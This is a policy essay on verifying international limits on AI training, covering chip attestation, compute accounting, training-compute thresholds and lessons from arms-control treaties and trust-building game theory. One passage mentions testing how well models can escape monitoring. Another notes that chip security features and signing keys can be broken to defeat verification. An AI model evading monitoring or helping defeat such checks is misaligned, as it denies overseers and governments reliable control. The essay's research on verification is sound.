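Some AI chips already have security features that engineers could adapt to produce a signed record of each job. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their data, so an inspector could test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to its owner. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried an early version with Anthropic. In principle, this approach gives the fullest view of a chip's work while revealing the least confidential information, much like the instrument that Los Alamos showed Russian visitors in 2000, which gave a yes-or-no result.

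But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features, and a government could spend far more on the attempt. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust records from chips designed by an American company, and in 1959 Moscow would not accept even American earthquake readings.

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The check works only if nobody can copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers.

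Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems. Power meters and temperature sensors can show whether a data centre is doing more work than its declared jobs require. Taps on the cables can sample the data that chips exchange, which gives better evidence but exposes more information. Any of these devices could hide tools for spying or sabotage, so Baker and colleagues want the two sides to agree on the design and take random samples apart. The Soviets had a similar right to study the American neutron detectors used at their missile bases.

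Scher and Thiergart find one cruder method especially promising. Inspectors could group chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each set and very slow ones between sets. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes little data to send, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables to check this, but would not need access to the code.

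The studies also describe "compute accounting", which would track hours of chip time much as Argentina and Brazil's accounts track kilograms of uranium. A data centre would register its jobs, and inspectors would re-run randomly chosen pieces to see whether they gave the recorded results. If 50 pieces in 1,000 were false, re-running 60 would catch at least one about 96 per cent of the time. The operator would then have to show that the remaining hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

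Re-running a job requires loading a company's most valuable secrets onto a computer that the inspectors also trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a small data centre where the inspectors provide and guard the machines while the inspected side controls what leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be hard to achieve.

Secrecy limits what even an invited inspector can report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent research group METR, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside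 organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would give inspectors useful practice. But Beijing has little reason to take METR's word for what was in the removed passages, even if American readers choose to.

### Staff and spies

Any of the people working on a large secret training project might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and interviews among the measures that need the least preparation, but how well these work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. The Soviet biological weapons programme was large, yet it ran for well over a decade before Pasechnik defected. Each government would also have to let its engineers talk to a body that reports to its rival.

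Intelligence agencies can monitor a rival state without its permission, but they often cannot publish what they know without exposing how they learned it. This weakened the American case against Russia's 9M729 missile, and it would also weaken a case built on a message intercepted from a data centre.

### How exact the accounts must be

If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 of them would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If a government hid 5 per cent of them, the 5,000 hidden chips would need about 19 months to finish the same run.

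Inspectors who could account for 95 per cent of these chips would therefore have more than a year and a half to find the rest. But a large country may have many more than 100,000 chips, and 5 per cent of a million could finish the same run in 58 days. What matters is the number of chips that inspectors cannot account for. It takes about 7,900 chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, and about 790 to perform 10²⁵. To rule out a secret run within a year, inspectors would have to keep the unexplained share below these limits:

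| Chips in the country | Cap of 10²⁶ operations | Cap of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.9% | 0.79% |
| 1 million | 0.79% | 0.079% |
| 4 million | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Four million chips is a realistic number. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre chips in 2023 alone, though to customers in many countries.

Slow cheating helps inspectors in one way, because it gives them more monthly estimates to average. Suppose each estimate of a site's work is typically off by 5 per cent in either direction. Over 19 months these random errors would mostly cancel out, and the average would typically be off by only about 1.1 per cent, so a steady gap of 5 per cent would stand out.

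A consistent error would not cancel out. Chips rarely run at full speed, because they spend time waiting for data. If inspectors believe that a job can use 38 per cent of a chip's top speed when the true figure is 40, they will miss 5 per cent of the site's work every month. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved research problems. Until researchers solve it, power meters alone could not support the figures in the lower rows of the table.

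### A weakening guide to capability

Governments usually learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it, so they have used training compute as an early warning. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 10²⁶ operations had emerged as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A cap at that level would have permitted all of those models. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that relying on this threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a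 Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which would require inspectors to detect training runs a tenth the size.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more. The commenter also guessed that recent improvements in method had cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If that happened every year, 5,000 hidden chips that need 19 months to train a model today could train an equally capable one in about six months next year and about two months the year after.

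Baker and colleagues expected this problem. They think no agreement can keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely, and that verifiers should instead monitor the most advanced work, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the ability spreads. On this view, a cap would still delay that spread, though by less if methods improve quickly. Limits on making chips could delay it longer, but would have serious drawbacks.

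A developer's total compute also still matters. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, from the research group Epoch AI. A developer that trains a model below the cap may use far more compute on experiments and on serving customers. A limit on total compute would therefore be less likely to become outdated than a limit on single training runs alone, but it would restrict far more ordinary business.

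In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but noted that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. A limit on loss alone might lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

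Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much AI research is done by AI. These tests measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does. But a rival could run them only from inside the other country's laboratories, whereas it can count chips with fairly limited access. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of such tests is still young and that inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use.

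### Whether chips can stand in for missiles

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that arms control has worked because inspectors could measure physical things against objective standards. They give the example of inspectors using neutron counts to distinguish one Soviet missile from another. They think AI has no equivalent measurement that can reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to infer what a model is doing from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

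Belfield argues that advanced AI is physical enough to check, because it depends on huge, expensive data centres and on chips that very few companies can make. Each item covered by the nuclear suppliers' export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. On this measure, inspectors could watch chips more easily than nuclear equipment.

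Chips are a physical sign of how much AI a country could train, while Fujimoto and Benz want a sign of what a particular model will do. Counting chips is like counting fermenters at a biological plant, since both have mostly peaceful uses and neither shows what the owner intends. Counting chips is more useful in one respect, because training an advanced model has so far taken thousands of them, whereas fermenters are common and even a very small one can be dangerous. Belfield acknowledged that the case for watching chips would weaken if methods improved greatly or if developers learned to train models across scattered sites. Anthropic's figures suggest that the improvement in methods is under way.

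### An agency, or a treaty with an end

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits. It would begin by testing advanced models, and only later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. Alongside it, a Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their domestic rules. Each chip would first get an identity number in a register, and random audits would follow.

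The gradual approach lets inspectors gain experience before much depends on them. It suits the United States and its allies better than China, which was left out of the network of safety institutes. Access to chips is also a poor reward for China, which already faces American export controls and is building its own chips. Chinese officials could call an agency on these terms unfair, as Argentina and Brazil said of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield thinks such institutions might take decades to build, and by then a cap on compute may have little effect.

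Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving existing applications in use. The research ban would be much harder to verify than the training limit, because an idea for a better training method takes up almost no space and needs no data centre of its own.

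AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, would delay superintelligence until 2040 but make all AI research public. Openness would leave little to steal and might calm each side's fears about the other's progress. But anyone running a secret project could also use every published improvement in method. For this reason, one reply on LessWrong concluded that such a pause could not last as long as its designers hoped.

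These proposals don't settle when an agreement should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none states the conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and would end. Their rules on ending mainly cover what happens when one country wants to leave. An AI agreement needs to state those conditions, because its members would be giving up large benefits and would want to know when they could have them.

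Finke compares several possible conditions. A fixed term is easy to verify, but developers would spend its last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept its judgement. Finke therefore recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. This carries a risk, because New START's fixed end date did not prompt its members to negotiate a successor.

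Under Finke's proposal, a country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build an advanced data centre. Members could then leave if an outsider was catching up, which might persuade a wary government to join. But this would also limit the agreement's protection, because a member with 100,000 of the chips in the example could legally begin a run of 10²⁶ operations on the day its notice expired and finish it 29 days later.

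## What separates the cases that built trust from those that did not

Argentina and Brazil are the only rivals in these cases whose governments clearly came to trust each other and still do. American trust in Moscow rose a great deal in the late 1980s and has since collapsed. Naval officers and weapons scientists on opposite sides often came to trust one another, but their governments mostly did not. In the other cases, governments at best became confident that a rival was keeping a particular rule, and the ban on biological weapons did not create even that confidence.

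| Case | What was at stake | What a rival could see | What checking could expose | Who met, and how often | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Bases and territorial claims | Any station, by visiting it | Very little | Governments, now yearly | In force, with strained meetings |
| Nuclear test bans | New nuclear weapons | Large tests from abroad, small ones poorly | Military secrets near the site | Experts and diplomats, on and off since 1958 | Partial ban in force, full ban not |
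| US–Soviet rules at sea | Collisions that could lead to war | Most violations | Almost nothing | Navies, in most years | Fewer incidents |
| US–China rules at sea | Collisions, and American surveillance | Most violations | Almost nothing | Militaries, yearly except when China broke off contact | Dangerous encounters continued |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ weapons | Almost no violations | Drug-industry and biodefence secrets | All parties, at least every five years | In force, though the Soviet Union cheated |
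| INF and New START | Missiles and warheads | Declared sites, by inspection | Details of bases and warheads | Inspectors, many times a year while inspections lasted | Both treaties have ended |
| Argentina and Brazil | A possible nuclear arms race | Declared nuclear material | Enrichment technology | Inspectors, more than 100 times a year | Still working |
| US–Russian laboratories | Theft of nuclear material | Joint work | Warhead design | Scientists, for about 20 years | Ended after 2014 |
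| US–Chinese laboratories | Security of nuclear material | Joint work | Warhead design | Scientists, for about four years | Ended after the Cox Report |
| US–China talks on AI | AI accidents and misuse | Little beyond what each side reports | Methods that also make AI more capable | Officials, in 2024 and again since September 2026 | Just beginning |
| AI summits, UN bodies and standards | Shared principles and vocabulary | Statements, not systems | Almost nothing | Dozens of governments, about once a year | No rule that binds both rivals |
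| Proposed limits on AI training | The lead in AI | Chips and large data centres | Models, code and data | Nobody yet | No agreement |

Twelve cases are too few to measure how much any one condition matters. But a single clear case can show that rivals can build trust without a given condition, or that the condition is not enough on its own.

### Parity, meetings and politics at home

Parity between rivals probably matters most for limits on numbers of weapons, which would keep the weaker side behind, and least for safety rules. Many scholars think that rivals limit their weapons only when they are about equally strong. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, allow that this may be true of China, which seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. The two sides were also roughly equal in the 1972 naval agreement and the Argentine–Brazilian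 inspections. But American laboratories began working with Russia when it could barely pay its scientists, and the growth of China's navy has not made encounters at sea safe. An article in War on the Rocks that looks beyond American–Russian treaties also questions the assumption that agreements must preserve parity.

Inspections can build trust even when they expose one side more than the other. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union opened far more sites than the United States did. It seems more useful for both sides to be equally exposed to the danger a rule is meant to reduce, because a navy that runs few surveillance missions, as China's did in 2012, gains less from a safety rule.

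Regular meetings are not enough to build trust. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have met for five decades without coming to trust one another. The American and Soviet navies benefited more from their meetings because they could discuss specific violations that somebody had witnessed. Governments can accuse each other at meetings on biological weapons, but nobody can determine whether the accusations are true. A willingness to negotiate is also weak evidence of good intentions, since states also negotiate limits on weapons to gain an advantage, as Maurer (2018) points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control*.

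Domestic support does more to explain how cooperation ended than how it began, as the fate of the Chinese laboratory programme after the Cox Report shows. Fear may be one source of such support. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that Cold War negotiators feared catastrophe in a way that is hard to recreate, because states have now had nuclear weapons for so long without using them. But fear can't be enough on its own, since it did not prevent the naval collisions of the 1960s.

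Shared rules tended to build trust when the rivals had already settled their main quarrel or when the rule dealt with something outside it, and this pattern fits the cases better than parity does. Argentina and Brazil settled the dispute over the Paraná dams before their presidents toured each other's nuclear plants. The two Koreas had not settled their main quarrel, and their joint commission never arranged an inspection. American and Chinese ships clashed mainly where their governments disagreed about the law.

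### When inspection endangers the host

Whether cheating could be detected separates the cases well. The naval agreement and the INF Treaty made most violations visible, at least while the inspections lasted, but the biological weapons ban did not. It is therefore puzzling that rivals do not let each other inspect everything.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that two states could limit their weapons without trusting each other if each had enough access to detect any cheating at once. But an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. If no level of access can reassure one side without endangering the other, the states make no agreement.

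This trade-off changes the calculation in the first section. There, inspections cut the loss from being exploited, *L*, from 1 to 0.25, which lowered the trust a state needed from 0.5 to 0.2. If both sides inspect, each must add to *L* the harm a hostile rival could do with what its inspectors learn. If that harm is 0.25, *L* is 0.5 and the state needs trust of 0.33. If it is 2, *L* is 2.25 and the state needs trust of 0.69, more than the 0.5 it needed without inspections.

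Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's examples. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons work, but that office also protected his life. High-level American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded. But Iraq had good reason to refuse even if it had no weapons to hide. The same caution applies to interpreting Russia's refusal to open its military biological sites, although Russia had a much worse record by then.

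Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to military aircraft quickly, so those limits would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

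The United States had the same difficulty with its own proposal for the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s it asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, which were less likely to catch cheating but protected other secrets.

One weak point in this theory is that it relies on governments' own estimates of the danger. Officials who dislike a treaty can always say that inspectors would learn too much. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet political leaders came to accept inspections partly because they decided their military had been hiding waste and incompetence, not vital secrets. Leaders who wanted an agreement less might have kept believing the generals.

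### Which technologies rivals can check

Vaynman and Volpe apply the trade-off to 24 military technologies. For each one, they ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use matters because inspectors would see many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of checking | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements checked by intelligence or limited inspections |
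| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since 1970, space technology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could verify. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to tell the difference would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies by written criteria, but they already knew how the talks had ended, so the grades may match the outcomes less closely than they appear to.

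Missiles became easier to monitor during the 1960s. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but in 1972 they limited the same kind of missile without inspectors, in the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets. By the late 1960s, the Soviets were moving their missiles into silos, while their space rockets were getting larger and still left from well-known launch sites, so photographs could distinguish the two. Better satellites and the changes in the rockets probably both helped.

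Formal verification is less common than the best-known treaties suggest. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University. They distinguished four levels of oversight:

- An independent body checks what states report.
- States report on themselves, and nobody checks.
- States can raise concerns with one another, but no binding procedure follows.
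- The agreement provides no oversight.

Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements were at the bottom level. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

The analysis came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, and its categories are rough. An agreement with no oversight provisions may still be easy to check, as the naval treaties between the world wars were. Wan and colleagues place SALT in an era of "independent inspection", although each superpower checked the other with its own satellites. The 40 per cent figure therefore describes the text of agreements, and the share that let a state cheat undetected could be quite different.

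They conclude that verification requires mutual trust when both sides feel vulnerable. The INF Treaty supports the point about vulnerability better than the point about trust, because American inspectors went to Soviet bases so that Washington would not have to take Moscow's word. But a host must trust inspectors not to misuse what they see, and Iraq had good reason to distrust the ones it hosted.

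### The right size for a first step

Rivals might build trust by starting small. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, recommends a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps trying to persuade others to match it. The idea leaves open how large the concession should be, a question Kydd answers using a two-round game.

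Two states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate on a lesser matter. Each sees what the other did, and then both choose again on the main matter. The second-round payoffs are those in the first section. The first-round payoffs are the same ones multiplied by *s*, so if *s* is 0.5, the lesser matter is worth half as much as the main one. Both states start with trust, *t*, below 0.5, too low for a well-meaning state to risk cooperating on the main matter straight away.

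The first step shows which states are well-meaning if they cooperate in it and hostile states refuse. Two well-meaning states then recognise each other and get 2 each in the second round. Any other pair gets nothing more, because neither state cooperates in that round.

A hostile state can refuse at once or pretend to be friendly:

- If it refuses, it exploits a well-meaning partner for 2*s* and gets nothing from a hostile one. Its average payoff is 2*st*.
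- If it pretends, it gets *s* from a well-meaning partner now and 2 by exploiting that partner later, but it loses *s* to a hostile partner. Its average payoff is *t*(*s* + 2) − *s*(1 − *t*), or 2*st* + 2*t* − *s*.

A hostile state does at least as well by refusing when the first step, *s*, is at least 2*t*. If the first step is smaller, the state would rather concede it and wait for the larger gain.

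A well-meaning state makes a similar comparison:

- If it cooperates, it gets 2*s* now and 2 later from a well-meaning partner, and loses *s* to a hostile one. Its average payoff is *t*(2*s* + 2) − *s*(1 − *t*), or 3*st* + 2*t* − *s*.
- If it refuses, it gets *s* from a well-meaning partner and nothing later, because that partner now takes it for hostile. Its average payoff is *st*.

Cooperating is at least as good when *s*(1 − 2*t*) ≤ 2*t*, or *s* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). If the first step is larger than that, even a well-meaning state is too afraid to take it.

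| Initial trust | Smallest useful first step | Largest useful first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% of the main stakes | 150% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 11% |

These limits match the predictions that Yoder and Haynes list for 18 combinations of trust and stakes. When trust is one third, for example, the range is 0.67 to 2, and they predict that first-round stakes of 0.8 and 1 will separate the two kinds of state but 0.6 will not. At exactly 2, a well-meaning state is indifferent, and they predict that it will refuse. Once trust reaches 0.5, there is no upper limit.

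The range never closes, so Kydd concludes that well-meaning states can always find a way to reassure each other. But when trust falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the range shrinks from about 27 percentage points to 5. No diplomat could tell whether opening a laboratory is worth 20 or 30 per cent of a later treaty, so deeply distrustful rivals could easily miss the range. Small steps are not necessarily the safest choice either. At trust of 0.2, a state would learn rather little from a step worth a tenth of the main stakes, because many hostile rivals would take it too.

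Changes at home can sometimes avoid this problem. In December 1986, a year before he signed the INF Treaty, Gorbachev let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile. Even a fearful government could take this step, because it did not depend on Washington doing anything in return and did not make the Soviet Union easier to attack.

### What happened when people played the game

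Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people at Purdue University in Indiana, nearly all of them undergraduates. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and gave each the payoffs of either a well-meaning or a hostile state. The payoffs were in money, and the best result in the second round was worth $1. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was well-meaning, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the main stakes to double them. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how sure they were.

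The results followed the pattern Kydd's theory predicts. Pairs of well-meaning players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate. First-round cooperation was also better evidence of good intentions when it was riskier. Well-meaning players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest.

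But people cooperated much less than the theory predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations, two well-meaning players should always end up cooperating. Across all trust levels combined, just over 40 per cent of such pairs did so, even at the best first-round stakes. When trust started at two thirds, the rate peaked at 54 per cent. When it started at one third, 60 to 80 per cent of well-meaning pairs failed to cooperate even after a middling first step. Low initial trust therefore reduced cooperation more than Kydd expected.

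Caution also cost the players money. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, a well-meaning player could expect 91 cents from cooperating first and 65 cents from refusing. Well-meaning players refused 43 per cent of the time even in games where they could expect to earn more by cooperating first. Those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes infer that only some people are disposed to assume the worst. If the same is true of leaders, a signal that reassures one government may not reassure the next.

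Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments. Officials have advisers and experience, so they might act more as the theory predicts, but they also have far more to lose by trusting the wrong rival. The experiment is better evidence that moderate steps work best than of how often they work.

### Rules that states already meant to keep

All these comparisons may reverse cause and effect. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that states mostly keep their agreements, but argued that this is often because states sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway.

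Suppose 90 of 100 states do not want nuclear weapons and sign a treaty against them, while the ten that might want them stay out. If five of those ten build a bomb, half of the non-members have one and no member does, even though the treaty has not changed any state's behavior.

Several of the cases fit this objection. Nixon renounced biological weapons before the convention existed, no government much wanted to militarise Antarctica, and Argentina and Brazil had largely made peace before their inspectors started work. Statistical studies have not settled the question even for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has far more members to compare. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 quantitative studies reached different results, and asks whether this kind of research can identify the treaty's effect at all.

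In CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the treaty's defenders point out that more than 190 states have joined and only North Korea has left. No state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This record is impressive, but the invented example would produce roughly the same one.

Changes in behaviour after a rule takes effect are better evidence than signatures that the rule made a difference. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies each changed practices that the other had complained about. The number of incidents stayed low even after relations soured, when a government that had signed only because of the thaw would have returned to its old habits. States also do not always sign only the rules they already intend to follow, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological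 Weapons Convention without meaning to keep it.

Downs and colleagues' argument weakens the claim that rules restrain states more than the claim that rules inform them. Brazil might never have built a bomb even without inspections. But Argentina could not be sure, and its inspectors now give it good reason to believe that Brazil has not diverted any declared material. A rule can therefore improve what a rival knows about a state's behaviour without changing that behaviour. Trust is harder to gain this way, because a hostile state would also keep a promise that required no sacrifice.

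### Applying the surviving conditions to AI

The best-supported conditions for building trust are that rivals can detect cheating without learning much else, one side starts with a step that a hostile state would be reluctant to take, contact continues through a crisis, and the main quarrel is about something other than the science or technology covered by the rules. AI currently falls short on most of these conditions.

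Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and armies and companies will use them for almost everything. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology as well as export controls, also includes the tension between transparency and security among the problems an AI agreement would have to manage.

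This reasoning is strongest against rules about what AI is for. It applies less to a cap on every training run above a certain size, because inspectors would not have to ask whether a run was military. Coe and Vaynman mention that between the world wars, the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have been much easier to check than a limit on tanks, but it might have harmed their economies too much. A cap on AI training would likewise be easier to check because it would also forbid peaceful work. How much it would forbid depends on where governments set the cap, and based on Anthropic's figures, an effective cap would probably now have to be fairly low.

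Inspectors who had to examine models or code would still see valuable secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside body could do the checking and report only whether each state was complying. Given Iraq's experience, Beijing would want proof that no American agency had people inside that body. Equipment that gives only a yes-or-no answer would help more, provided both sides could take it apart.

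Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour where states cannot limit capabilities. The 1972 naval agreement did this by forbidding mock attacks while leaving both fleets free to grow. The United States and China could similarly promise not to use AI systems to attack each other's power grids or nuclear command systems. The victim would notice the effects of an attack without having to inspect the other side's models. But it may not know who was responsible, or whether the damage came from an attack at all, whereas a captain could see whose ship was about to hit his. A state could also invoke such a rule only after suffering some damage, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge.

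The incident channel that the two governments announced in September probably requires too little of either to reveal much about their intentions. A hostile government would agree to it as well, because it too would want to avoid an accidental war. For evidence about each other, American and Chinese officials need a step that a government planning to cheat would resent, such as letting the other side count the chips in several large data centres for a year. Nobody can say what percentage of a later agreement that step would be worth, and the two sides may well misjudge it if trust is very low. McNamara proposes that the European Union might go first, because it gives military advantage less priority. A European concession might set a useful example, but Washington would learn nothing about Beijing from it.

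Argentina and Brazil settled their main quarrel first, but the United States and China are unlikely to do so because they are competing over AI itself. Their first dialogue on AI took place within trade negotiations, where an argument over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. Setting the dates of later meetings in advance, and agreeing that a dispute is a reason to hold them, would give the dialogue some of the protection that the US and Soviet navies' reviews had in the 1980s.
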